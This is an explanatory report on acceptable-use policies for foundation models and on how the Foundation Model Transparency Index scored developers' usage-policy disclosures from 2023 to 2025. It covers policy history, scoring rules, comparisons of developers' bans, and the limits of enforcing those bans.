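# Acceptable-use policies for AI models and how the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them

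## What an acceptable-use policy is and how the index tests for one

An acceptable-use policy (AUP) is a set of binding rules for how people may use a product or service. Developers of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, publish such policies for their models, and some call them usage policies. A typical policy bans malware, harassment and spam, and some ban dozens of other things. Since October 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a scorecard run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has checked whether major developers disclose these rules, awarding one point out of a hundred if they do.

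### Where the rules sit and what makes them bind

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers. The policies list types of content that users must not generate and whole fields in which they must not deploy the model. A policy binds customers because it is part of the contract they accept, either the terms of service or the model's licence. The developer can limit how many queries a violator may send or ban the account.

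Developers put the rules in one of three places. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a standalone policy that covers all their models. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. Other companies put the rules in their terms of service. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has them in a section headed "Community Guidelines". Meta put the rules for Llama 2 in that model's licence. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that users can download its trained parameters and run it themselves. Klyman's table of 30 developers lists 15 policies in terms of service, ten standalone policies and five in licences.

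The sorting is a little rough. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, wrote a separate policy for its model Falcon 180B and then incorporated it into the model's licence, so the policy could go under either heading. Klyman looked for a policy first in a developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, and accepted a separate document only if one of those two made it binding.

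### Model cards, model behavior policies and other neighbours

Developers publish several other documents that look like AUPs. A model card is a short document released with a model that usually describes the model's intended uses and lists those that are out of scope. It is not an enforceable contract, and licences and terms of service seldom refer to it. Using a model for an out-of-scope purpose goes against the developer's advice but does not in itself break an agreement.

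BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, has both warnings on its model cards and restrictions in its licence. The card for one of its smaller versions, BigScience's *bloom 560m*, has a section on what users "ought not do" with the model. That section refers readers to an attachment to the BLOOM licence for the detailed usage restrictions. The licence cites the model cards as the basis for some of those restrictions. A warning can therefore originate on a model card, but it becomes binding only when someone copies it into the licence.

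A model behavior policy sets out what the model itself should produce or refuse. Developers enforce it by training the model on human feedback to refuse certain requests, or by filtering its outputs. It overlaps with an acceptable-use policy, since one way to stop users from generating malware is to build a model that won't write any. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 says that the company removed some training data that violated its usage policies. When Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused too much, it defined an unsafe prompt as one that violated its acceptable-use policy. But Klyman notes that behavior policies generally cover more. Many developers train their models to be polite, though none of them forbids users to generate something rude.

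Two more kinds of document can change what a given customer may do. Klyman's blog post *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, which has the same title as the paper, describes policies for application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which other software calls a model. These policies govern what a customer does with the connection, while an AUP governs the content the model produces. Private contracts with cloud companies and other firms that resell access often contain their own use restrictions, and outsiders cannot tell how far these alter the public policy.

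### Origins of the practice

In February 1992, the US National Science Foundation issued an AUP for the NSFNET backbone, the research network that carried much of the early internet's traffic. Partan (1992) posted the text to a mailing list under the subject line "Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks". The policy first states that the network exists to support open research and education, then lists eight acceptable uses and two unacceptable ones. It allowed users to announce a new product for researchers but not to advertise it.

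Two years later, in *Ways to Define User Expectations*, a memo for network operators, Manning and Perkins (1994) wrote of such policies that "Everyone has one, whether published or not." They told operators to inform users of the rules, since users could not otherwise know what to expect. They also noted that a policy needs a way to secure compliance, but did not analyse this further because it varied too much from site to site.

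Websites, social media platforms and cloud providers adopted acceptable-use policies. The July 2021 version from AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, binds customers when they use the service. It lists things they may not do, beginning with illegal or fraudulent activity.

Two documents from the spring of 2022 set the pattern for language models. One was the Responsible AI License, or RAIL, that BigScience (2022), the open research collaboration that built BLOOM, issued for the model on May 19. The RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes such licences, calls it the first of its kind. BigScience had used the Apache 2.0 licence, which puts no limits on use, for the resources that went into developing BLOOM, but it attached 13 use restrictions to the model itself. They forbid, among other things, harming minors, impersonating people, publishing machine-written text without saying so, and providing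 medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on, modified or not, must put the same restrictions into their own agreement with the next user. That clause matters for an open-weight model because the original developer has no direct contact with most of the people who run it.

The other document, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), appeared two weeks later. It was a joint statement with Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also sold access to language models. It recommended that providers publish usage guidelines prohibiting material harm, "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing" (faking grassroots support). It said the guidelines should also name the domains where use "requires extra scrutiny" and ban high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Providers should enforce the guidelines through rate limits, content filters, monitoring, and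 approval of applications before they go live. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive quotations, as did Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who later helped to create the index, though he added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the end result.

### How the index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) breaks transparency down into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. The indicators fall into three domains: 32 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 33 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and 35 concern its distribution and use, including usage policies. The first edition scored ten companies, each on a single flagship model, using only what the companies had made public by September 15, 2023. Two researchers independently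 scored each company on each indicator, noting a source and a written justification. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67) and settled the others by discussion. The companies then had two business weeks to object. Eight of the ten did, contesting an average of 8.75 scores each and gaining an average of 1.25 points. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) changed the procedure by having 14 developers submit their own reports on the indicators.

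For every score, a developer gets the point only if its documentation states the information explicitly or explicitly points to it. It gets no point for language that is too vague or for a relevant document it failed to link. A developer that openly says it does not do something generally gets the point, because it has still informed the public about its practices.

### The uses indicator and its four companions

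This report follows indicator 74, "Permitted, restricted, and prohibited uses", and calls it the "uses indicator". Its 2023 wording was: "Are permitted, restricted, and prohibited uses of the model disclosed?" Under the scoring note, a developer earned the point by disclosing any two of the three.

The note defines only the middle term. A restricted use is one that needs more scrutiny, such as the developer's permission or a separate contract, before the developer allows it. For example, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) added approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses to the company's policy. The BigScience licence calls its 13 banned uses "restricted uses", but all of them are prohibited uses in the index's terms.

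The note does not define "permitted", which leaves scorers some discretion. For example, the BigScience licence says that use of the model may include creating any content, fine-tuning, running and evaluating it. Scorers could treat this as a disclosure of permitted uses or as boilerplate that any licence would contain. Because the point requires only two categories, a generous reading of one such sentence can determine whether a developer earns it.

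Four more indicators share the usage-policy subdomain, the index's name for a group of related questions:

- **Permitted and prohibited users** (73) asks who may use the model at all. The limits might concern countries, industries such as weapons manufacturing, or competitors of the developer.
- **Usage policy enforcement** (75) asks how the developer identifies banned users and uses, and what it then does about them. A single line reserving the right to terminate accounts does not suffice.
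- **Justification for enforcement action** (76) asks whether users learn the reason when the developer bans or limits them, for example which part of the policy they violated and when.
- **Usage policy violation appeals mechanism** (77) asks whether users have a way to contest such a decision.

Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2022 best-practices statement for all five usage policy indicators, and the statement's "extra scrutiny" domains became the index's restricted uses. Model behavior policies have a separate group of three indicators. One of these covers how the two policies fit together, for instance what the model does when a user tries to generate spam that the usage policy forbids.

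### A worked example

Suppose a developer's entire policy bans users from writing malware, harassing people, sending spam or impersonating anyone. The policy scores zero because it discloses only one category, prohibited uses. If the developer adds the line "Use of the model in medical products requires our written approval," the policy also discloses a restricted use and scores one. The table applies the 2023 rule to these two versions and three others.

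| Invented policy | Permitted | Restricted | Prohibited | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four bans | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Forty bans, each precisely defined | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Four bans, plus approval for medical products | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| One ban, plus approval for medical products | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A list of allowed uses, plus approval for medical products, and no bans | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |

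The second row shows a weakness in the rule. A customer learns far more about what will get an account closed from forty careful bans than from one, but the forty score lower. The rule still has some merit, because a hospital reading a bare list of bans that doesn't mention medical use can't tell whether that use is allowed or whether nobody considered it. A second category answers some of these questions. The NSFNET policy of 1992, which listed acceptable and unacceptable uses under separate headings, would have passed.

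None of these results depends on whether the bans are clear or complete. Every row would be the same if the developer left "harass" undefined and omitted weapons from the policy. A policy that forbade only "misuse" might well fail the general rule against vagueness, but that rule requires only that the developer state its prohibited uses. The note for indicator 74 doesn't specify how precise a ban must be or how many bans a policy should contain.

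A developer doesn't have to enforce its policy to earn the point, either. If the invented developer has never suspended an account and never intends to, it still keeps the point for its medical-products line. If it announces that it does not enforce its policy, it also earns the enforcement and justification points under the scoring notes.

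## The 2023 and 2024 editions: who disclosed what

All ten developers in the October 2023 edition earned the point for the uses indicator, but fewer earned points on the other four usage-policy indicators. Five disclosed who may use their model, and three explained how they enforce their policy. Only two disclosed whether users get a reason for an enforcement action, and only two disclosed a way to appeal. Together, the developers earned 22 of 50 possible points, which matches the 44% average that Bommasani and colleagues report for the usage-policy subdomain.

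Every developer passed the uses indicator, so the differences in their subdomain scores came from the other four indicators. OpenAI led with four points out of five. Google, Anthropic and Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, had three each, and Meta, Stability AI and Cohere had two. AI21 Labs, Amazon and Hugging Face had one. Their single point must have come from the uses indicator, so none of these three disclosed who may use the model or anything about enforcement, the reasons for it, or appeals.

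This order differs considerably from the overall ranking. Meta had the highest total in the index (54 out of 100) but came in the middle on usage policy, while Inflection, one of the three lowest-scoring developers overall, tied for second. The three developers that released their model weights, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, averaged 33% on usage policy, compared with 49% for the seven that did not. But the open developers had higher averages in 17 of the index's 23 subdomains.

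A likely reason is that enforcement works differently for the two groups. Bommasani and colleagues judged each developer's disclosures about distribution and use by one main channel. For GPT-4 that was OpenAI's own API, where OpenAI can monitor and close accounts. For BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, it was Hugging Face's public model library. Nobody can suspend a person who has already downloaded the weights, so a developer that releases them has less to disclose about suspensions and appeals.

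### The objection from open-model developers

On October 26, 2023, EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, published a critique of the index on its blog. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) argued that the index itself was at fault. Its four authors disclosed that they had either helped to build BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that did.

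Their main complaint about the policy indicators is that the index treats a model and a hosted service as the same thing. A research group makes a model once, documents it in a paper and releases it under a licence, whereas a company runs a service continuously under terms of service. They wrote that questions about banned users, reasons for enforcement and appeals are "totally reasonable" for a company selling access but "nonsensical for a research project".

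They also objected that a developer with corporate terms of service could earn points that a developer with an open licence could not. They argued that software licences are generally enforceable contracts with clear terms, whereas terms of service are often loose. They said BLOOMZ had lost points for failing to disclose permitted users and permitted model behaviors even though its RAIL licence covered both. They counted at least seven points wrongly withheld from BLOOMZ on these grounds, and their corrected score for the model across the whole index was 85%.

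The complaint is only partly right. BLOOMZ got the uses indicator, so the scorers didn't disregard open releases on what people may do with the model. It is less clear whether BLOOMZ should have got the point for permitted users. The licence's 13 restrictions concern uses and don't single out any group of people, which could be read as allowing anyone to use the model or as not addressing who may use it. The scorers withheld the point in 2023. The critics have the better case on enforcement, reasons and appeals, because a zero there could mean that a company was hiding its procedures or that a research project had none to describe.

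The critics had raised some of this with the index's authors before publishing. On related questions about user data, the authors replied that they would award points to a developer that disclosed it did not store or sell such data. The EleutherAI critique called this unreasonable, because researchers would have to foresee and disclaim everything that someone might criticise them for. It also predicted that companies with enough staff would write a document for every item on the checklist and raise their scores without changing what they do.

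### Companies file their own reports

The May 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators but scored companies on reports they submitted. The researchers asked 19 developers for reports, and 14 agreed. Companies could include information they had never published and could contest their scores in writing and in virtual meetings over about two months.

The public reports show, for each indicator, the company's statement, the scorers' justification and whether the disclosure is new. This partly answers the objection about silence, because the reports gave a developer with no appeals process an obvious place to say so.

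Stanford CRFM (2024), the university centre that runs the index, reported a mean score of 58, up 21 points from October 2023, and a top score of 85, up 31. All eight returning developers improved. However, the mean covers only companies that volunteered, and five declined. Cohere and Inflection were in the first edition but not the second.

The table shows the usage-policy points for the ten developers scored in 2023 and for Microsoft, one of six developers added in 2024. The 2024 points for returning developers are their 2023 scores plus the changes given in the 2024 paper. The models are those listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024) and in the first edition.

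| Developer | Model in 2023 | Points out of 5 | Model in 2024 | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 4 | GPT-4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 3 | Claude 3 | 5 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra API | 5 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | 3 | Not scored | – |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 2 | Llama 2 | 2 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 2 | Stable Video Diffusion | 3 |
| Cohere | Command | 2 | Not scored | – |
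| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 1 | Jurassic-2 | 5 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | 1 | Titan Text Express | 4 |
| Hugging Face and partners | BLOOMZ | 1 | StarCoder | 5 |
| Microsoft | Not scored | – | Phi-2 | 5 |

AI21 Labs and the Hugging Face entry each gained 80 percentage points, Amazon gained 60, Anthropic and Google gained 40 each, and Stability AI gained 20. Meta's and OpenAI's scores did not change.

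One of the two largest gains comes from comparing two different projects, so it doesn't show that any developer improved. BLOOMZ came from BigScience, while StarCoder, a model for writing code, came from BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow. The scores show only that BigCode disclosed more than BigScience had. Bommasani and colleagues had filed BLOOMZ under Hugging Face because they wanted a company they could track over time. The critics objected to that as well, pointing out that only four of BLOOMZ's 19 authors were affiliated with Hugging Face, against three each from EleutherAI and Yale. The other seven returning developers still made a large gain, from 46% to 80%.

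AI21 Labs is the more interesting case because both editions scored it on the same model, Jurassic-2, and its score rose from one point to five. The company may have written new policies in those seven months or only answered questions that its public documents had left open, and the score would be the same either way.

Meta was also scored twice on the same model and did not earn three of the points, while OpenAI had only one left to gain. At least one of the five indicators is very easy to satisfy. Under the scoring note for justification, a developer earns the point even by disclosing that it gives users no reasons when it acts against them.

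### Full marks for having no rules

Microsoft released Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that puts no restrictions on use. Klyman notes that developers of open-weight models increasingly attach a standard set of use restrictions to their licences. Phi-2 earned all five usage-policy points without them.

Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft*, the transparency report for Phi-2, gives Microsoft's whole disclosure for the uses indicator as "not applicable, mit license" and the scorers' justification as "No use restrictions per MIT license". The same two lines appear under enforcement, justification for enforcement and appeals. The scorers marked all four disclosures as new. The licence was already public, but Microsoft had not previously stated that the questions did not apply. If the scorers had worked only from public documents, as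 they did in 2023, Phi-2 would presumably have kept only the fifth point, for permitted users.

This result is easy to defend for the uses indicator. A developer that states it has no restrictions has told users that everything is permitted and nothing is prohibited, which covers two of the three required categories. The result is about as easy to defend for enforcement and justification, where it is enough for the developer to state that it does no enforcement.

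Microsoft's point for appeals is harder to justify. The note awards the point "if the developer provides a usage policy violation appeals mechanism" and gives no other way to earn it. Microsoft has no such mechanism because there is nothing to appeal. The scorers seem to have applied the index's general principle that openly saying "we don't do this" counts as disclosure.

Under that principle, a developer gets credit for disclosing a fact, not for the fact itself. For example, one indicator outside the usage-policy group covers how the developer monitors use of the model. According to its note, a developer can earn the point by disclosing that it does not monitor a channel. Microsoft left that entry blank in the same report and got zero.

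To justify the permitted-users point, the scorers wrote that Phi-2's weights were openly available and that "the model license addresses this indicator". They did not mark this disclosure as new, so they were relying on the licence alone. This is much the same argument that the critics had made for BLOOMZ, and it had failed in 2023. The wording of the indicator had not changed, so either the scorers had accepted the critics' view or they applied the test differently to two open models.

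Microsoft offered Phi-2 both as a download and through Azure, its cloud service. "No use restrictions" is a fair description of the downloaded model, but Azure's terms of service, which the scorers accepted for a separate indicator, may well limit what a customer can do. An Azure customer would have to read those terms to know whether the description also applied to the model on Azure.

Phi-2, which had no rules, scored five out of five on the subdomain, while Llama 2, whose licence lists prohibited uses, scored two. Both scores can be correct as measures of disclosure, but a reader who took them as a sign of how carefully each company governs the use of its model would rank the two in the wrong order.

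### The average for 2024

The 2024 paper gives the usage-policy subdomain an average of 57%, which is hard to reconcile with the individual results. Across 14 developers, that average means 40 points out of 70. The eight returning developers scored 33 out of a possible 40 (82.5%), and Microsoft scored five, for a total of 38. That leaves two points for Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Mistral and Writer combined.

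For that to be true, at least three of the five must have failed the uses indicator, which every developer had passed in 2023. Mistral would be a particularly strange case because it released its flagship, Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also has no use restrictions. If the scorers had treated Mistral 7B as they treated Phi-2, Mistral alone would have earned five points and the average would be at least 61%.

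A later count of the 2024 results narrows the possibilities slightly, with ten of the 14 developers passing on enforcement, eight on appeals and seven on justification. Microsoft and the returning developers total only nine, so at least one of the ten that passed on enforcement must be among the other five. That accounts for one of their two points, so at most one of them could have earned the uses indicator. If all 14 had earned it, the average would be at least 63%. The 57% is arithmetically possible but probably too low, unless one of the reported changes is wrong.

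Nine developers very likely earned the uses indicator in 2024. Five certainly did, because they had full marks in the subdomain: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, BigCode and its partners, Google and Microsoft. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI very likely did, because they had earned it in 2023 and their subdomain scores did not fall. How many of the remaining five developers earned it depends on which average is right.

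Most of the new points in the 2024 count came from disclosure of enforcement, appeals and justification. Three of ten developers disclosed enforcement in 2023, compared with ten of 14 in 2024. The number disclosing appeals rose from two to eight, and the number disclosing justification rose from two to seven. Each 2024 figure includes Microsoft, which had no usage policy for Phi-2 to enforce.

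## What thirty policies said in 2024, and the charge of vagueness

A developer can earn the uses indicator even if its rules are unclear or badly chosen, so someone has to read the rules to judge them. Klyman, who co-led the index, read the 30 policies described earlier as they stood in April 2024. The resulting paper appeared that October in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

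### How the study counted bans

Klyman read each policy line by line and added every distinct ban to a running list of categories, using the developers' own wording. Bans on different actions involving the same subject counted as one category, so "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" became "spam". Klyman then read the policies again and checked every line against the finished list. A policy scored 1 in a category if it stated that ban in nearly identical language, and 0 otherwise. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 categories.

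The rule about near-identical language means the coder doesn't have to guess what a company meant, but it can make policies look more different than they are, because two developers' bans on the same thing may not be counted as the same if the wording differs. Klyman acknowledges in the blog post that the count misses many similar bans for this reason. Small coding decisions also change the totals. The Klyman data set has 128 categories, one more than the paper. The blog post lists six developers that ban weapons-related content, and the paper lists those six and Amazon.

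Anthropic's policy had the most bans, 69. OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each, and Meta and Stability AI had 44. At the other end, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) had six and Together, which sells access to open models, had seven. Klyman reports that developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 bans and the others 20. (The second figure looks slightly low. If the three closed policies that the paper names as the shortest really are the shortest, the average must be at least 21.)

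Klyman offers a few reasons why open developers ban more, even though they have the least control over their users. Many reuse a standard licence with a long list of restrictions, and the sample excludes open developers with no policy. Open developers also can't enforce most of their bans against individuals, so adding another has little downside.

Twenty-six of the 30 policies banned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 banned harassment or abuse. Only 21 named child sexual abuse material or other harm to children. Eight named medical advice and seven named weapons. More policies named misinformation than child abuse, which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. This is weak evidence, because all 30 policies banned illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material without naming it. A lot of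 misinformation is legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to say so.

Other differences do look like choices. Nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Baidu and DeepSeek closely followed Chinese regulatory guidance in banning content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state. Some bans protect the developer rather than the public. Six policies prohibited training other models on the model's outputs, and another 16 prohibited using the model to build a competing service.

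### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic compared

The table compares three policies from 2023: the one OpenAI adopted in February, Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, and version 1.4 of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect in September. The wording of OpenAI's military ban comes from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

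| Subject | OpenAI | Meta (Llama 2) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Banned "military and warfare" | Banned military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses | Banned weapons and battlefield management, but not all military use |
| Political campaigning and lobbying | Banned both | No specific ban | Banned both for businesses |
| Sexual content | Banned adult content, adult industries and dating apps | Banned sexual solicitation and sexual violence, but not pornography in general | Banned pornography and erotic chats |
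| Legal, medical and financial advice | Banned tailored legal or financial advice without expert review, and banned diagnosis | Banned unlicensed practice of any profession | Allowed businesses to give it with expert review and disclosure |
| Police and courts | Banned "high risk government decision-making" | No specific ban | Banned parole and sentencing decisions and most law enforcement uses |

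Anthropic's list is long partly because the company had a second set of rules for businesses. Some of these were quite exact, such as the rule that American police forces could use its models to summarise documents or analyse data on the location of missing persons, but for little else. The conditions on professional advice were close to what then counted as a restricted use in the index.

Klyman points out that a company that fine-tuned Llama 2 into a sexual chatbot might not have violated Meta's policy, while OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited such products. Anthropic also gave an email address for questions about whether a use was permitted. Meta asked users to report violations and bugs, but its policy offered no way to ask for a ruling in advance.

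### How similar the policies were

Klyman also calculated how much each pair of policies agreed, using the simple matching coefficient. This is the share of the 127 categories in which two policies have the same value. Two policies count as agreeing on gambling, for example, if both ban it or if neither mentions it.

Short policies look alike when categories that neither policy bans count as agreement. The startup Reka had 15 bans and TII had six. Even if they had no ban in common, they would differ in only 21 categories and agree in the other 106, which is 83%. A measure that ignored the categories missing from both policies would put their agreement at zero.

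The score can instead understate agreement when one policy is much longer than the other. If Anthropic had banned everything that TII banned, the two policies would still differ in Anthropic's other 63 categories, so they would agree in 64 out of 127, or about 50%. A customer who obeyed Anthropic's policy would also be obeying TII's, but the score would make the two look largely unrelated.

Klyman groups the policies of Reka, TII and Together as highly similar, with agreement above 0.9. Reka and TII must share at least five of TII's six bans to score that high, which is a real resemblance. But TII and Together would pass 0.9 with only one ban in common.

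Amazon's cloud business sold models from seven developers in the study, including Anthropic and Amazon itself. The most practically important finding is that Anthropic's policy had an agreement score below 0.6 with each of the other six. The policies' different lengths alone don't explain the low scores. If Anthropic had banned everything Meta banned, the two would have agreed in 80% of the categories. A score below 0.6 means that at least 13 of Meta's 44 bans, and at least 14 of Cohere's 46, had no match in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's policy will have included some of these in different words, but probably not all.

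Klyman concludes that Amazon would have to enforce several substantially different policies. Amazon could instead apply the strictest rule in each category to every model, but customers would then lose uses that their chosen model's developer allows. Klyman found little evidence that companies reselling models had set up filters to enforce each developer's rules.

### Undefined words and catch-all bans

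A long policy can still be vague. Llama 2's policy lists "Operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" under a general ban on activities that risk death or bodily harm. Meta did not define "critical infrastructure" or "heavy machinery".

Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn transcribed speech into commands for a robot. Meta could plausibly claim that the company had violated the policy. The company might answer that its robot is small and could not hurt anyone. But the policy sets no threshold for "heavy", and it is unclear whether it bans the listed uses only when they are dangerous or treats them all as dangerous. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend another model. Meta kept the same wording in its Llama 4 policy, which is in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences.

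Catch-all bans raise a different problem, because users have to know the law to tell what is prohibited. Llama 2's list of illegal activities includes "Any other criminal activity", and Anthropic's policy prohibited "any illegal activity". Neither policy specified which country's law applies, which can decide whether a use involving gambling or defamation is prohibited. More than 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal anyway, so TII's six bans cover much more than the number suggests.

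On January 10, 2024, OpenAI replaced a specific ban with a general one. The Intercept reported that the old policy had listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among activities with a high risk of physical harm. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. In its changelog, OpenAI said only that the update made the policies clearer and gave more guidance for particular services. The change was easy to miss. Writing for a project that tracks companies' terms, Bai (2024) described the new universal rules in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* as the existing restrictions, rephrased with added examples.

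OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that a principle like "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped", but declined to say whether it covered all military use. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the new language vague. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons.

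OpenAI defended the change by saying that the old wording had been unclear too. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it was not clear whether the ban on "military" uses would have allowed this. That is a fair point, but OpenAI could have written an exception. The new text did not make clear whether an army could use ChatGPT to plan supply routes or sort intelligence reports. The old ban was clearer, but OpenAI had refused the year before to tell The Intercept whether the company would enforce it.

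### The case for broad terms

No developer can list every harmful use of a general-purpose model in advance. Klyman argues that catch-all bans cover the risks nobody listed, and that tying them to the law lets a policy's coverage change when the law does. If a country outlaws a new kind of deepfake, a policy that bans illegal content can cover it without a rewrite. A short policy can also be strict. Klyman cites the Allen Institute for AI, whose policy was the only one to single out military surveillance.

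This is a good defence of bans on illegal content, because legislatures and courts supply the missing definitions. It is a much weaker defence of "heavy machinery", a term that Meta doesn't take from the law, so customers have to guess what it means. OpenAI's ban on harming others falls between the two. It covers injuries that no list would have included, but OpenAI decides disputed cases such as military logistics.

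The complaint continued after 2024. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five large providers as of November 2025 and found them uneven, with Google's in particular "broad, vague, and light touch".

### Useful work that the bans can block

Even a clear ban can affect people it was not meant for. Five of the 30 developers prohibited some content about illegal drugs. Klyman argues that this affects both drug dealers and social services that try to make drug use less dangerous. Similarly, a ban on sexual content stops sex workers from using a chatbot to answer clients, even though using one might spare them some harassment.

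How much a drug ban restricts legitimate uses depends on its wording. Anthropic prohibited instructions on how to create illegal substances or facilitate their exchange, which doesn't cover a leaflet on avoiding overdoses. Meta prohibited assistance with activities that risk death or injury, including any use "related to" illegal drugs, which could well cover the leaflet.

Developers can choose not to enforce a ban in such cases, and Klyman expects some will. That helps an individual more than a charity, which may not want to build a service that depends on a company not enforcing its own contract.

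Safety researchers face the same difficulty. Much of their work is red teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws, which often requires asking for content that a policy forbids. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with acceptable-use policies, which found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against this work. Some developers avoid the problem by releasing research models with no use restrictions.

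The problem extends beyond security testing. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic's restrictions on inferring people's emotions could hinder social scientists, and that its rules on deceptive techniques create uncertainty for psychologists, whose experiments often deceive participants. OpenAI required users to get its approval for national security purposes, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. This seems more useful than tolerating research case by case, because a university could check the terms before starting a project.

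### Who carries the responsibility

An acceptable-use policy also moves responsibility from the company that built the model to the person using it. Meta's Llama licences go further and require users to indemnify the company against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. The companies promise little in return. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of six generative AI services from the viewpoint of a European consumer, found that all six disclaimed any assurance about the quality, availability or appropriateness of the service, even for paying customers.

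Holding users responsible is reasonable when they set out to do harm, for example by generating material that promotes self-harm and spreading it online. The developer may have had no way to foresee this. But Klyman points out that the same ban also applies to a person in distress who asks a chatbot about hurting themselves. That person is unlikely to have read the policy, and a contract is a poor way to protect them, but the developer can at least change how the model responds.

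### Enforcement after the download

Even a company that can close accounts might not do so. Klyman notes that Google disclosed it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. A developer can do little more than threaten to sue someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that the threat is worth much. A licence normally works because a copyright owner gives permission on certain conditions. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights, which are long lists of numbers produced by training, so there may be nothing to license. The developer could still argue that the user broke a contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. A contract also binds only those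 who agreed to it, so it would not cover a stranger who finds a model's output online.

The record up to December 2024 fits this view. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts, but that none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. They had good opportunities to do so. Almost all the licences for openly released image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain terms that would prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented, and many people have used the models to make them. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites offering such images. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses by statute instead of relying on companies' terms.

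A ban can still change behaviour without a lawsuit. Klyman expects private companies to comply with open-weight licences because breaking them carries legal risk while the courts have not settled the question. Most users also have no interest in making prohibited content. The bans therefore work best on law-abiding companies, including the robotics firm that can't tell whether its work counts as operating heavy machinery, and worst on people who intend to do harm.

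Another drawback of use restrictions is that they disqualify models with released weights from being open source. By definition, open-source software and models cannot restrict what people use them for. Twelve of the 30 developers released the weights of their main models but prohibited certain uses, so those releases did not meet this definition, although the press often called such models open source. Mistral avoided this problem by releasing the weights of Mixtral-8x7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict use, and putting its 38 bans in the terms for its own services.

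## From 2025 to December 2026: a revised test and rewritten policies

The first two editions of the index used the same 100 indicators. In the third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. They argued that some of the old indicators had awarded points for information that was not useful, so they made several of them stricter.

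### The new wording of the uses indicator

The uses indicator kept its name and became number 94. It now covers which uses the developer's policy explicitly allows, conditionally permits or strictly disallows on the developer's top five distribution channels. A distribution channel is a service where people can query the model or a place where they can download its weights. In 2023, the scorers looked at one main channel per developer. Covering five is an improvement in principle, because a customer who reaches a model through a cloud company may face different rules from one who goes straight to the developer.

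The scoring notes, which Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces next to OpenAI's answers, require much less than the question suggests. As before, a developer earns the point by disclosing two of the three categories, and "a rough characterization" is enough. It can also earn the point by having a general acceptable-use policy and confirming that the policy applies on all five channels. The notes don't specify how many categories such a policy must cover. Under a literal reading, a policy that lists only banned uses would earn the point, though it would have failed in 2023.

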